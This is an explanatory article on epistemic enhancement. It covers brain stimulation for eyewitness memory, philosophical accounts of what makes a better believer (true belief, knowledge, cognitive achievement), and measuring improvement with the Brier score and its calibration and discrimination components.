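# Epistemic enhancement: using technology to make people's beliefs and reasoning more accurate

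## What epistemic enhancement is

Epistemic (knowledge-related) enhancement is the deliberate use of technology to make people better at forming beliefs. A person who improves is right more often, makes fewer errors in predictable directions, and has a better sense of when to trust their own judgment. The means could be a drug, a training course, an electric current passed through the scalp, a piece of software or a conversation with an AI system. The idea grew out of an older debate about cognitive enhancement, which concerns memory, attention and other mental abilities, and writers often don't distinguish the two.

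### An eyewitness and a magnetic coil

Vedder and Klaming (2010) made an early and detailed proposal in *Human enhancement for the common good*. They suggested stimulating eyewitnesses' brains with magnetic fields during police interviews, so that courts would have more accurate testimony.

They imagine a hiker, Chris, who sees a married couple, Anna and Ben, standing at a precipice. A little later Anna is dead at the bottom. The police learn that she had recently bought life insurance, and her relatives speak of trouble in the marriage. Several weeks after the fall, the police ask Chris what he saw, and he cannot say exactly. A neurologist then uses transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) on him while an officer interviews him. A coil held against his scalp produces a magnetic field, which passes through the skull and induces electrical currents in the brain. Chris now remembers that Anna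 tripped over a rock and that Ben tried to hold her, and Ben goes free.

The proposal addresses a real problem, because police and judges rely heavily on witnesses, whose memories change after the event. Vedder and Klaming cite a 1974 experiment in which the psychologists Loftus and Palmer asked people who had seen a car accident to estimate the cars' speed. People gave higher speeds when asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into each other" than when they "hit each other".

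The evidence for the coil was thinner. Vedder and Klaming relied mainly on two laboratory studies of false memory. One used magnetic stimulation and reduced false memories by 36%, according to the other, *Temporal Lobe Cortical Electrical Stimulation during the Encoding and Retrieval Phase* (Boggio, Fregni and colleagues, 2009), which used a weak electric current instead of a coil. The reasoning in both was that the front part of the temporal lobe helps to label things by concept, so briefly disrupting it should make people recall what they met more literally and fill in less from expectation. In experiments of this type, people study lists of related words (candy, sugar, chocolate), and a false memory is a word such as "sweet" that fits the list but was never on it. Remembering a word list is very different from remembering what happened at a cliff edge.

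Later experiments, mostly with electric current, have not shown that brain stimulation would make courtroom testimony reliably more accurate. The closest test of the courtroom idea is Haciahmet, Friehs and colleagues (2024), *Anodal tDCS of the left inferior parietal cortex enhances memory*. Sixty people watched a television series about a fictional terrorist attack, heard a recording that contained some wrong details, then answered questions under real or sham stimulation. The stimulated group recalled more of what they had seen, but both groups also "remembered" about 27% of the planted details, and the current made no difference to that. Arar, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal tDCS fails to modulate memory retrieval in younger and older adults*, stimulated a different region in 150 younger and 91 older adults, the largest double-blind trial of its kind, and found no effect on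 memory. The word-list result also looks narrow. Alonso, Díez-Álamo and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Over the Right Anterior Temporal Lobe*, note that stimulating the left side reduces false memories for lists of associated words but not for lists drawn from a single category. Their own attempt on the right side had no effect. Vedder and Klaming acknowledged that the magnetic coils of their day reached only the surface of the brain, and hoped for better ones. Coils still cannot act directly on the hippocampus, a deep structure central to memory, though the review *From Correlation to Causation* describes signs that they can influence it indirectly.

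Even if the coil worked, Chris's new account could still be wrong, as Vedder and Klaming acknowledge. He may have stood too far away to see properly, and a neurologist can't restore details weeks later that Chris never saw. Earlier questioning may have altered his memory. Chris had to infer that Ben "tried to hold her" from the movement of Ben's arm and the look on his face, and reaching out to grab someone can look much like reaching out to push them. The police would also have to take the neurologist's word about a technique whose standards experts are still working out.

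Vedder and Klaming reply that these problems affect every way of questioning a witness, not just TMS. That is fair, but the police still cannot tell whether the interview succeeded. Chris's confidence will not help them. *False memories in forensic psychology* (Pérez-Mata and Diges, 2024) reviews half a century of experiments and concludes that once people accept a suggested detail, their confidence, response speed and way of describing the memory do not reliably distinguish true memories from false ones. In the story, nobody checks Chris's account against other evidence.

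### Belief, credence, reliability and bias

What exactly would have improved in Chris, had the procedure worked? Some ordinary terms need fixing before anyone can answer.

A belief is the state of taking something to be true. Chris believes that Anna tripped, and whether that belief is true depends on what happened at the cliff, not on how vivid it feels to him. Beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. If Chris thinks Anna is three times as likely to have tripped as not, his credence that she tripped is 0.75. Two witnesses can give the same answer with very different credences. A court would want to know those credences, provided that the witnesses are calibrated, meaning that their credences match how often they turn out to be right.

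The reliability of a method of forming beliefs is the share of the beliefs it produces that are true. Someone who identifies the right face in 70 line-ups out of 100 has a method with a reliability of 0.7. That figure describes the method, not any single belief, so it still applies when they pick the wrong person. Reliability depends on surroundings as well as on the person. Believing what strangers say is more reliable among honest people than among swindlers.

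A bias is a systematic error in judgment that leans in a predictable direction. A witness whose speed estimates rise whenever the question contains the word "smashed" is biased, while one whose estimates scatter evenly above and below the truth is only inaccurate. A better-known example is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept information that fits what one already thinks. *Improving knowledge acquisition and dissemination through technological interventions on cognitive biases* (Stammers, 2019) illustrates it with political conservatives, who are more likely to deny that humans are causing climate change, even among people with a better grasp of science.

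Stammers also argues that reducing bias does not automatically increase knowledge. Favouring what fits one's existing beliefs does no harm when those beliefs are true, and the mental shortcuts that produce biased judgments also produce many accurate ones. Shutting down such a process entirely would leave a person struggling to form any new beliefs. If the technology ever exists, Stammers would therefore prefer to remove particular biased associations and leave the general process alone.

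### Therapy, enhancement and intent

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) distinguish therapy, which corrects a specific disease or defect, from enhancement, which improves a capacity in some other way. They doubt that the distinction has much practical importance. A healthy person with a naturally poor memory might take a drug and still remember less than someone in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease whose memory was good to begin with. The drug would still count as an enhancement because it treats no identifiable disorder.

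Medical regulation relies on the distinction between treatment and enhancement more than the distinction can easily support. Bostrom and Roache (2009) observe in *Smart Policy* that drug companies had developed every licensed drug with some enhancing effect to treat a condition such as narcolepsy or attention-deficit disorder, because the licensing system had no place for medicines that improve healthy people. Someone who simply wanted to concentrate better needed a diagnosis to get such a drug. The distinction hardly matters to a court, because accurate testimony is equally useful whether a device restored the witness's memory to normal or raised it above normal.

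The definition most useful here identifies an enhancement by its purpose. Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, takes it from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who defines a biomedical enhancement as a deliberate intervention that aims to improve a normal human capacity, or to create a new one, by acting directly on the body or brain. Because the intervention only has to aim at improvement, the definition leaves open whether it improves anything and whether the improvement would be good all things considered. Some writers instead call an intervention an enhancement only if it is good, which leaves little to argue about.

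An attempt to improve a witness's memory could make it less accurate, even when made in good faith. Investigators have tried drugs, hypnosis and guided imagination to help witnesses remember, but Vedder and Klaming reject these methods because they carry a substantial risk of creating false memories. Pérez-Mata and Diges report that when researchers repeatedly ask adults about a plausible childhood event that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, about 15% come to remember it in detail. The figure rises above 35% when the researchers add techniques such as picturing the scene.

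### From cognitive to epistemic enhancement

Bostrom and Sandberg define cognitive enhancement as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind". It can involve changing systems that process information inside the head or adding to those outside it, so both a pill and a computer can qualify. The core capacities are the ones people use to take in, select, understand, retain and apply information. Learning a narrow skill or facts about a single subject does not count.

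Danaher coined the narrower term "epistemic enhancement" for any biomedical measure whose purpose is to strengthen people's capacities for gaining knowledge or to give them new ones. The knowledge may be theoretical, practical or moral. Eyewitness stimulation qualifies because its purpose is to give the court knowledge of a past event.

The two definitions overlap a good deal, and Danaher expects that many cognitive enhancers could serve as epistemic ones, but they differ in what counts as success. A drug that doubled the amount a reader retains from a newspaper would be a good cognitive enhancer, but it would double the retained falsehoods along with the facts, so the proportion of the reader's beliefs that are true would be no greater. A reader who learns to check who wrote a story before believing it will probably form more accurate beliefs, with no change in memory or quickness.

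The restriction to biomedical means suited Danaher, who wanted the term for an argument about the legitimacy of courts and legislatures, but it is hard to defend as a general limit. Bostrom and Roache count the web and e-mail among the most powerful cognitive enhancements so far, and place academic peer review on the same spectrum. They put typical gains from biomedical methods at 10–20% on some laboratory task, while memory tricks can improve performance on a specific memorisation task by 1,000% or more. Drugs may still have the broader effect, and neither figure measures whether people end up believing what is true. Still, leaving out teaching and computers would exclude most of the plausible candidates for epistemic enhancement, so here the term covers training, software and AI as well as medicine. It means any intervention intended to improve how people form beliefs, with improvement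 judged by accuracy, knowledge or understanding. Cognitive enhancement means an intervention intended to improve mental capacities, whether or not beliefs become more accurate.

### The person, the tool and the information

An intervention of this broader sort can change the person, a tool the person uses, or the information the person receives. Vedder and Klaming's coil acts on the person, while an AI system that answers a user's questions is a tool. The police interview is the simplest example of changing the information. An officer who asks how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, rather than "smashed" into each other, gets a less inflated estimate from the witness.

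Success looks different depending on whether the technology changes the person, the tools they use, or the information they receive. If a training course has improved a person, the improvement should still show after the course ends, when no one is helping. A tool may make people more accurate while they use it but no better without it. It can also do harm that is easy to miss. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. A user who would otherwise have had no belief on a matter can therefore end up with a false one. Better information can correct many people's beliefs at once without making any of them better at judging the next thing they read.

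The places also interact. Stammers worries that a technology that erased a teacher's stereotype about a group of students might also obscure the social and historical injustices that partly explain why students' achievements differ and justify giving some of them extra support. Stammers would therefore have the intervention prompt its user to consider that history, which adds a change in information to the change in the person. AI makes the places even harder to separate, since an AI system is both a tool for the person who consults it and a source of text that other people will read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) therefore treats aligning AI agents with people's epistemic goals and strengthening the surrounding information infrastructure as separate tasks.

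### What has to be settled

Anyone who proposes an epistemic enhancement should say whether its aim differs from making people cleverer, whether that aim is worth pursuing, and how anyone could tell that it had been achieved.

Answering these questions takes several kinds of evidence and argument. Philosophical argument can explain what makes one believer better than another, but only studies of how people differ can show whether those who do well on intelligence tests also reason well and believe accurately. Measuring success is partly a mathematical problem, because a score must reward accurate credences rather than boldness or caution. Given a sound measure, controlled trials can test whether a particular drug, course or AI assistant improves people's scores, and observing tools in everyday use can suggest whether the effect survives outside the laboratory. Deciding whether greater accuracy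 is worth the effort and any loss of privacy or independence requires moral and political argument, informed by surveys of what people want from such tools, because trials cannot settle it.

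## What counts as a better believer: arguments from epistemology

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has three main candidates for what an epistemic enhancement should increase: true belief, knowledge, and cognitive achievement (getting something right through one's own ability). In ordinary life they usually occur together. For example, a witness who watched an accident from close by and remembers it correctly has all three. Philosophers invent cases in which a person has some of the three but not all, and some of these cases involve devices similar to ones that people might want to build.

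### True belief

Veritism is the view that true belief is the only thing of basic epistemic value. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, named it. Berker (2013), who argues against theories of this kind in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, divides it into three claims: true beliefs are good as ends, false beliefs are bad as ends, and nothing else is good or bad as an end from the epistemic point of view. Veritists value evidence and careful reasoning only as ways of reaching the truth.

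The definition needs both of its first two clauses, a point philosophers usually credit to William James. Someone who cared only about gaining truths could believe every claim and its denial, while someone who cared only about avoiding errors could believe nothing. If errors didn't count, a drug that made people believe whatever they heard would be an excellent enhancer. One way to balance the two goals is to give each true belief one point and subtract w points for each false one, so a person with 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones scores 70 − 30w. James's argument rules out a w of zero and an infinite w, but veritism alone doesn't determine which value in between is right.

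Which truths a person gains also matters, since few people would be better off for memorising an old telephone directory. Ahlstrom's *On Epistemic Agency* (2010) defends veritism but counts only true beliefs that answer questions the person is asking. (Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout also weigh significance, along with the resources needed to reach an answer.) The answers must also be informative: a mechanic who asks what made an engine fail learns nothing from the true reply "something". On this view, one method is better than another if it gives the person more true answers, or a higher share of true answers, without doing worse on the other measure. If it does better on one measure and worse on the other, Ahlstrom calls the two methods epistemically incomparable. Practical considerations may still settle the choice, as when a mistake would do serious harm.

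Ahlstrom doubts the view, held by most philosophers, that knowledge is better than mere true belief. Suppose two people correctly believe that a train leaves at nine, one who guessed and one who read a reliable timetable. Reading the timetable is the better method, but since both beliefs are true, it is hard to see what the timetable adds to the second belief. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the truth of the belief seems to swamp whatever value the method had. Ahlstrom thinks that people who prefer knowledge to lucky guesses are really comparing methods, and a veritist can easily explain why a reliable method is worth having.

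### Chip and Chip*

Carter and Pritchard, in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that a perfectly accurate method can still leave something out. They imagine Chip, who has a computer chip in his brain and doesn't know it. Whenever he considers which way he is facing, he can't help forming a belief about it, and the belief is always correct, but he has no idea why. A second character, Chip*, has an equally accurate implant that works together with the rest of his mind. He understands why he gets directions right and can give good grounds for his beliefs.

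The case adapts an older one by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, which Tomczyk (2021) quotes at length in *Knower at Risk*. A surgeon implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, and he then has accurate thoughts about the temperature all day. The thoughts slightly puzzle him, but he never checks whether they are right. When he thinks it is 104 degrees, he is correct, but most people who hear the story deny that he knows it.

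Chip and Chip* have gained the same number of true beliefs about direction, so the true-belief account implies that their implants have enhanced them equally. Carter and Pritchard find that incredible. They say Chip* is surely closer to the ideal, and an account that counts only true beliefs cannot explain why.

A veritist can reply that Chip* will gain more truths later. If his implant gradually became less accurate, he would have some chance of noticing, whereas Chip would go on trusting beliefs that he never understood. Carter and Pritchard anticipate this reply and change the story so that Chip acquires exactly the same true beliefs in the future as Chip*. They maintain that Chip* is still in the better position.

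That rejoinder relies heavily on the reader's intuition. In real life, people who know where their beliefs come from catch more of their own errors, and it is difficult to set that expectation aside for a thought experiment. If Chip* understands why he is right, he also already has true beliefs about his own reliability that Chip lacks. Carter and Pritchard could equalize the number of true beliefs by giving Chip some unrelated ones, and many readers would still rather be Chip*. But a veritist who counts only answers to questions that matter can say that Chip*'s true beliefs about his reliability are worth more than Chip's unrelated ones.

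Whichever side is right, the example exposes a practical problem, because both men would get full marks on a test of direction-finding. Anyone who thinks Chip* has the better implant needs another test, such as checking whether each man notices when someone tampers with his implant.

### Knowledge, luck and understanding

The knowledge account handles Chip's case better. On this account, cognitive enhancement aims to help people accumulate knowledge. Carter and Pritchard find this view on both sides of the bioethical debate. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, for example, describe enhancement as a way to acquire knowledge faster. Many epistemologists hold that reliable beliefs of unknown origin don't amount to knowledge. If they are right, Chip* has gained knowledge but Chip hasn't.

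Carter and Pritchard nevertheless reject the account. Their argument starts from an example in which genetic enhancement has made a detective, Lestrade, much better at seeing how facts explain one another. The police give him ten facts about a murder scene and three suspects, and he quickly works out that Mr X did it. A colleague who takes Lestrade's word for it also knows that Mr X is the murderer. But the colleague can only say that it must be Mr X because Lestrade said so, while Lestrade can explain the reasoning and so has what philosophers call understanding-why.

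This doesn't threaten the knowledge account if understanding why something happened is just knowing its cause. Carter and Pritchard argue that understanding is different from knowing, using a case in which luck leaves someone with understanding but not knowledge.

On a common view, knowledge requires safety, meaning that the way a person formed the belief could not easily have led to a false one. Luck can make a true belief unsafe in two ways. With intervening luck, something comes between the belief and the fact. For example, a walker sees a sheep-shaped object in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The belief is true only because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the object. With environmental luck, nothing comes between the belief and the fact, but the person could easily have been wrong in those surroundings. For example, a driver sees a real barn in good light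 and believes it is a barn, but the district is full of fake barn fronts that would have fooled him just as well.

Carter and Pritchard apply the distinction to two men who come home to find their houses on fire. Alexander asks a woman in a fire officer's uniform what happened, and she says faulty wiring caused it. She is on her way to a fancy dress party and made up the answer, which happens to be true. Ethan asks the same question and gets the same answer from a real fire officer who knows the cause. But everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is going to the party, and if Ethan had asked one of them, he would have formed a false belief.

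Neither man's belief is safe, so on the common view neither knows why his house burned down. Alexander doesn't understand why either, because he has only an explanation that a stranger made up. But Ethan heard the explanation from someone who knew, and he already grasps how bad wiring can start a fire, so Carter and Pritchard see no reason to deny that he understands why it happened. Someone can also know the cause without understanding it, like an eight-year-old who hears from a fire officer that faulty wiring burned down the school but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

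Lestrade would be in Ethan's position if his ten facts were genuine but he could easily have picked up a forged list from the same desk. He would no longer know that Mr X is guilty, yet his enhanced ability would be working exactly as before, and he would understand why the facts point to Mr X. Carter and Pritchard conclude that an enhancement can succeed without producing knowledge.

The argument has two weak points. It depends on the verdict that Ethan understands but doesn't know, and some philosophers still hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge. It also relies heavily on one unlucky investigation. On the knowledge account, an enhancement puts people in a better position to gain knowledge, and Lestrade's improved reasoning would do that in most of his cases. Carter and Pritchard answer as they did with Chip, by asking whether two people are equally enhanced if their enhancements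 bring them the same knowledge but only one of them also gains understanding.

This time the answer is easier to accept, because it is clear what Lestrade's colleague is missing. If one of the ten facts turned out to be false, Lestrade could work out whether Mr X was still the most likely culprit, while his colleague would have to ask him.

### Achievement

Carter and Pritchard themselves propose that cognitive enhancement aims at higher levels of cognitive achievement, where an achievement is a success that comes mainly from the person's ability. Suppose an archer shoots well, but a dog snatches the arrow in flight and drops it in the bullseye. She has shown skill and hit the target, but the hit is not her achievement, because of this intervening luck. If the dog jumps and just misses the arrow, the hit is her achievement, even though she could easily have failed. Achievement is therefore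 compatible with this second kind of luck, called environmental luck, and they found that the same is true of understanding, which intervening luck also rules out.

A cognitive achievement is a true belief that a person owes mainly to their own cognitive ability. Understanding why something happened is only one kind. An operation that sharpened someone's eyesight would let them get more things right by looking, without improving their understanding, and Carter and Pritchard want to count that as an enhancement. Implanting true beliefs would not count in itself. A tourist who asks a passer-by the way to a landmark gains knowledge, but this is not much of a cognitive achievement because most of the credit belongs to the passer-by.

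Ethan is an awkward case because he too got his answer by asking someone. Carter and Pritchard have to say that Ethan earns enough of the credit by understanding how fires start, while the tourist does not earn enough by judging whether the passer-by looks drunk or confused. That may be right, but it makes the line between achievement and mere reliance depend on how much the listener does with the answer, which varies between listeners.

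Ahlstrom had already criticised an earlier version of the idea. Pritchard had asked readers whether they would rather succeed at something or succeed through their own ability, if the practical results were the same, and expected them to choose the second. Ahlstrom replies that this preference wouldn't show that achievement has *epistemic* value. Pleasure may also be worth having for its own sake, but nobody thinks it makes people better believers. On this view, achievement may be part of a good life, but it isn't one of the things an epistemic enhancement should increase.

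If the achievement account is right, it matters how much of the work a drug or device does. Carter and Pritchard imagine a mathematician who takes modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, and solves a problem she would otherwise have given up on because she was tired. The solution is still hers, because the drug wouldn't have helped someone who couldn't do the mathematics.

Ernest Sosa, a leading figure in this tradition, has suggested a stricter rule. He compares drug-enhanced abilities to those of the cyclist Lance Armstrong and denies that they are real competences. In *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, Carter points out that for Sosa knowledge requires competence, so the mathematician would not know her own result. Dropping the rule altogether would be no better, because a person could then get credit for a belief that the drug alone produced. Carter instead borrows two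 conditions from work on moral responsibility. The process that produces the belief must respond to reasons, so that different evidence would have led to a different belief, and it must be the person's own. Reasoning enhanced by modafinil should meet the first condition, because it will be sharper and so respond to evidence at least as well as the person's original reasoning did.

External devices raise the same question of ownership. Tomczyk observes that when someone reads a sum off a calculator, nobody has done any adding, so there is no achievement to credit to anyone. A defender of extended cognition, the thesis that some thinking takes place partly outside the head, would say that whether the person deserves credit depends on how they and the device work together. On this view, a device is part of a person's cognitive system if it is well integrated with the rest of their thinking,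 with continuous feedback between the two. Carter and Pritchard give the example of smart glasses that keep a patient's vital signs in a surgeon's field of view throughout an operation. If the glasses are part of how the surgeon thinks, what she notices with their help is her own achievement.

Carter and Pritchard use the thesis, without trying to prove it, to show that critics of enhancement assume people can earn credit only for what happens inside their bodies. Tomczyk agrees that a device must be properly integrated before its user can claim credit for the result, but she rejects the further requirement that the user and the device causally influence each other. She also argues against treating the two together as a single knower.

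### One false belief for many true ones

All three accounts describe something that is good for people to have more of. This raises the question of whether someone may accept a false belief now to gain many true ones later.

Berker imagines an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and who is too poor a liar to fake belief. With the money, the scientist would make discoveries, correct many old errors and end up with far more true beliefs. If only the total of true beliefs minus false ones matters, the scientist should apparently come to believe in God. Yet almost everyone would say that a belief adopted for this reason is unjustified.

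The story is modelled on a case from ethics in which a doctor cuts up one healthy patient to save five others. Critics of utilitarianism say that by permitting this, it ignores the separateness of persons. Berker argues that veritism likewise ignores the separateness of propositions, because whether a belief about God is justified doesn't depend on how it would affect one's beliefs about chemistry.

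A veritist might try counting only the truths that a person holds at that same moment, which would exclude the scientist's future discoveries. Berker responds with another case, in which someone believes three equally plausible claims that cannot all be true. A friend who knows the solution says that exactly one is false, but the thinker gives up after a few minutes and goes on believing all three. If a falsehood is w times as bad as a truth is good, this scores 2 − w, while suspending judgment scores zero. Believing all three therefore scores higher whenever w is less than 2, and if w is 2 or more, a longer list of claims creates the same problem. Berker thinks that similar cases are a problem for theories on which the good to promote is knowledge, understanding or coherence.

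Goldman's own theory of justification, reliabilism, seems less vulnerable to this objection. It holds that a belief is justified only if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. Believing things against excellent evidence does not tend to do so, and the scientist's belief is therefore unjustified however much good would come of it. Berker's counterexample is someone who believes, of any number they are asked about, that it is not prime. This method is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and about 92% of the first million, and its success rate rises towards 100% as primes become rarer. Yet the resulting belief that 7 is not prime is hardly justified. Goldman defended reliabilism against this criticism, and Berker (2015) replies in *Reply to Goldman* that these defences either restrict what counts as a process in an implausible way or fail to rule out similar counterexamples.

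The prime-number rule shows that judging an enhancement by its success rate alone can be misleading. A person who followed the rule would nearly always be right about large numbers but would be no better at telling primes from other numbers.

In *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* (2020), Ahlstrom-Vij (the Ahlstrom who defended veritism in 2010) and Dunn agree that reliabilism blocks exchanges like the scientist's. Under reliabilism, there are some things one should not believe, even if believing them would have the best possible effect on one's stock of truths. But they argue that a reliabilist has no good reason to accept this limit.

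Their example is climate change. They argue that most people on both sides hold their views because people like them hold those views. This is an unreliable way to form beliefs, since different political groups believe incompatible things, but it can lead to the truth. Communicators can present the science in a way that suits the values of people who deny climate change, or find experts whom those people already trust, and this may be the only practical way to persuade them. A reliabilist who wants more true belief in society should welcome the result, but must also say that these people ought not to form the belief in that way.

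Reliabilists value justification only as a means to truth. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn consider it a kind of fetishism to insist on justification when it gets in the way of truth. They advise giving up reliabilism for epistemic utilitarianism, the view that people should form beliefs in whatever way most increases true belief across the community. They accept that this has an odd consequence for Conrad, a character they take from Julia Driver, who argues so badly that everyone who listens to him rightly concludes the opposite. Conrad's own epistemic state is terrible, but he may have a duty to stay that way if his neighbours learn enough from him.

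Berker asks what someone should believe about each proposition, and the scientist's story is convincing on that question. A person choosing an enhancement asks whether it will leave a believer better off overall, and by that standard it sometimes looks harmless to accept a false belief in order to gain many true ones. Chemistry teachers start with a picture of the atom that is false in several respects because pupils who learn it go on to learn much more. Berker concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a veritist who assesses only whole systems of belief. Berker objects that this kind of veritism is no longer a theory of what to believe, but judging a chemistry course doesn't require one.

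An intervention that made Conrad a worse believer so that his neighbours could learn more would have improved the community's beliefs, but nobody would call it an enhancement of Conrad. The climate campaign gives people a true belief on an important subject but leaves the way they form beliefs as unreliable as before. It therefore counts as an improvement if the aim is true belief, but not if the aim is achievement.

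### An oracle, a tutor and a pill

The choice of account matters when deciding between devices. Suppose a student believes an answer to each of 100 medical questions, and 70 of her answers are true and 30 are false. The first device is an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains. The second is a tutor that makes her work through the reasoning and leaves her with 85 true answers and 15 false ones. The third is a pill that lowers overconfidence. She stops believing the 20 answers she was least sure of, 5 of which were true, and keeps 65 true answers and 15 false ones.

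On the true-belief account, the oracle comes first with 100 points, followed by the tutor with 85 − 15w and the pill with 65 − 15w. Without any of them, the student scores 70 − 30w, so the pill helps only if a false belief is more than a third as bad as a true one is good. Ahlstrom's version doesn't settle whether the pill helps, because the share of her answers that are true rises from 70% to 81% while the number of true answers falls from 70 to 65. The oracle's lead may be temporary. If the student loses the oracle and faces 100 new questions, she is back where she began, whereas some of what the tutor taught her should carry over.

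On the knowledge account, the oracle still ranks first only if the student has good reason to trust it. If she has checked its record, she is like the tourist who asks the way, and she gains 100 pieces of knowledge. If its answers simply appear in her head, she is like Chip and gains none, so the tutor ranks first. The pill creates no knowledge directly and could destroy some, because she can't know what she no longer believes. The pill would help if she then checked what she had come to doubt.

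On the achievement account, the tutor does best because the student reaches the answers largely through her own ability. The oracle does badly because she doesn't deserve the credit for its answers. It would do better if it gave explanations she could follow, as the fire officer did for Ethan, or if it became so integrated into her thinking that a defender of extended cognition would count it as hers.

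The pill is hard to classify because Carter and Pritchard use "cognitive success" to mean true belief, so dropping a false belief doesn't strictly count as a success. Carter's conditions suggest distinguishing two versions of the pill. One might sharpen the student's own sense of which answers are shaky, so that her doubts follow the evidence. Another might lower her confidence in everything equally, whatever the evidence, and it would be odd to credit her with the result.

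A pill could also help her without changing any of her answers. It could lower her confidence in each one from 99% to 70%, which is how often she is right. She would still have 70 true and 30 false beliefs, so counting them would show no improvement, but she would know much better how far to trust herself.

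## How epistemic improvement can be measured

A score that compares people's credences (how confident they are in each belief) with the truth can show whether they know how far to trust their beliefs, which a count of true beliefs can't. The best-known score of this kind comes from meteorology, where forecasters state probabilities and soon find out whether it rained.

### Calibration and discrimination

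Someone is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims they think 70% likely are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* quotes an early version of the idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He held that if someone is going to think the same way about every yellow toadstool, their confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

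Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to what is true than to what is false. A person who knows only that 30% of yellow toadstools are poisonous, and says "30%" about each one, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are poisonous. Someone who says 60% about every poisonous toadstool and 40% about every safe one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because all the toadstools rated 60% are poisonous.

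Real forecasters usually fall between these extremes. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives the results of 85 rain forecasts. It rained after 7% of the forecasts that put the chance of rain below 20%, and after 50% of those that put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could evidently tell wetter days from drier ones, but they overestimated how well they could do so.

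### The Brier score

Brier proposed a single number for judging such records. For each claim, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), square it, and average the squares over all the claims. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Saying 90% costs 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. (Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, so the original scores are twice as large.)

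Squaring the gap gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose someone's real credence in a claim is p and they state q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The stated probability q affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals the person's real credence p. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating one's real credence always gives a better expected score than stating anything else, as it does here.

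The plain, unsquared gap isn't proper. Someone with a credence of 70% would expect an average gap of 0.42 if they reported 70% but only 0.30 if they reported 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, with three claims of which exactly one must be true. A person who gives each a credence of one third has a total gap of 4/3, while one who gives each a credence of zero has a total gap of 1. The second person therefore scores better, despite being certain that every claim is false when one must be true.

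Infinitely many scoring rules are strictly proper, and philosophers have struggled to show that the Brier score is the right one. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew derived it from conditions on any measure of inaccuracy. One of these conditions required the measure to depend on ordinary straight-line distance, and they gave no reason for choosing that distance over others. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain of something false. Since two proper rules can rank the same two people differently, experimenters should choose their rule before they see the results.

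### One score, two improvements

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, researchers sort the claims into groups by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true, averaged over all the claims. Discrimination is the squared gap between the share of claims that are true in each group and the share that are true overall, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the share of all claims that are true multiplied by the share that are false, so it depends only on the claims and not on the person judging them.

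Suppose a person judges 20 claims. She assigns a 90% probability to 10 of them, of which 7 are true, and a 10% probability to the other 10, of which 3 are true. Half of the 20 claims are true, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table compares her score with the scores from saying 50% every time and from three ways of doing better.

| What the person does | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
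|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right on 7 in 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% or 30%, right on 7 in 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right on 8 in 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Says 80% or 20%, right on 8 in 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

She knows something about these claims, but she scores no better than someone who says 50% to everything, because her overconfidence worsens her score by as much as her knowledge improves it. If she restates the same knowledge as 70% and 30%, her score falls to 0.21, although she has learned nothing new. If she keeps her 90% and 10% but learns enough to be right on 8 in 10, it falls to 0.17. Part of that improvement comes from better calibration, since 90% is a smaller exaggeration for someone who is right 80% of the time. If she learns that much and also changes her estimates to 80% and 20%, her score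 falls to 0.16.

A fall in the Brier score can therefore come from better calibration or better discrimination, and a trial that publishes only the total doesn't show which improved. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Anyone with the woman's past record could read "70%" wherever she writes "90%", but nobody could work out from the record which of the ten claims were false. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), people who had watched a cautious AI became better calibrated at judging blood cells, but their discrimination improved no more than that of the comparison groups.

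Calibration still matters. If a treatment is worth giving only when the diagnosis is at least 80% likely to be right, a doctor who is right only 70% of the time when she says 90% will give it to patients who shouldn't have it.

Someone who predicts every day that there will be no major earthquake tomorrow will get a Brier score close to zero, because the questions contain almost no uncertainty, which is one of the terms in Murphy's formula. Comparing people's scores is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions. Small samples are also misleading. Someone who is right 90% of the time in the long run will still get 7 or fewer right out of 10 about once in every 14 sets of 10.

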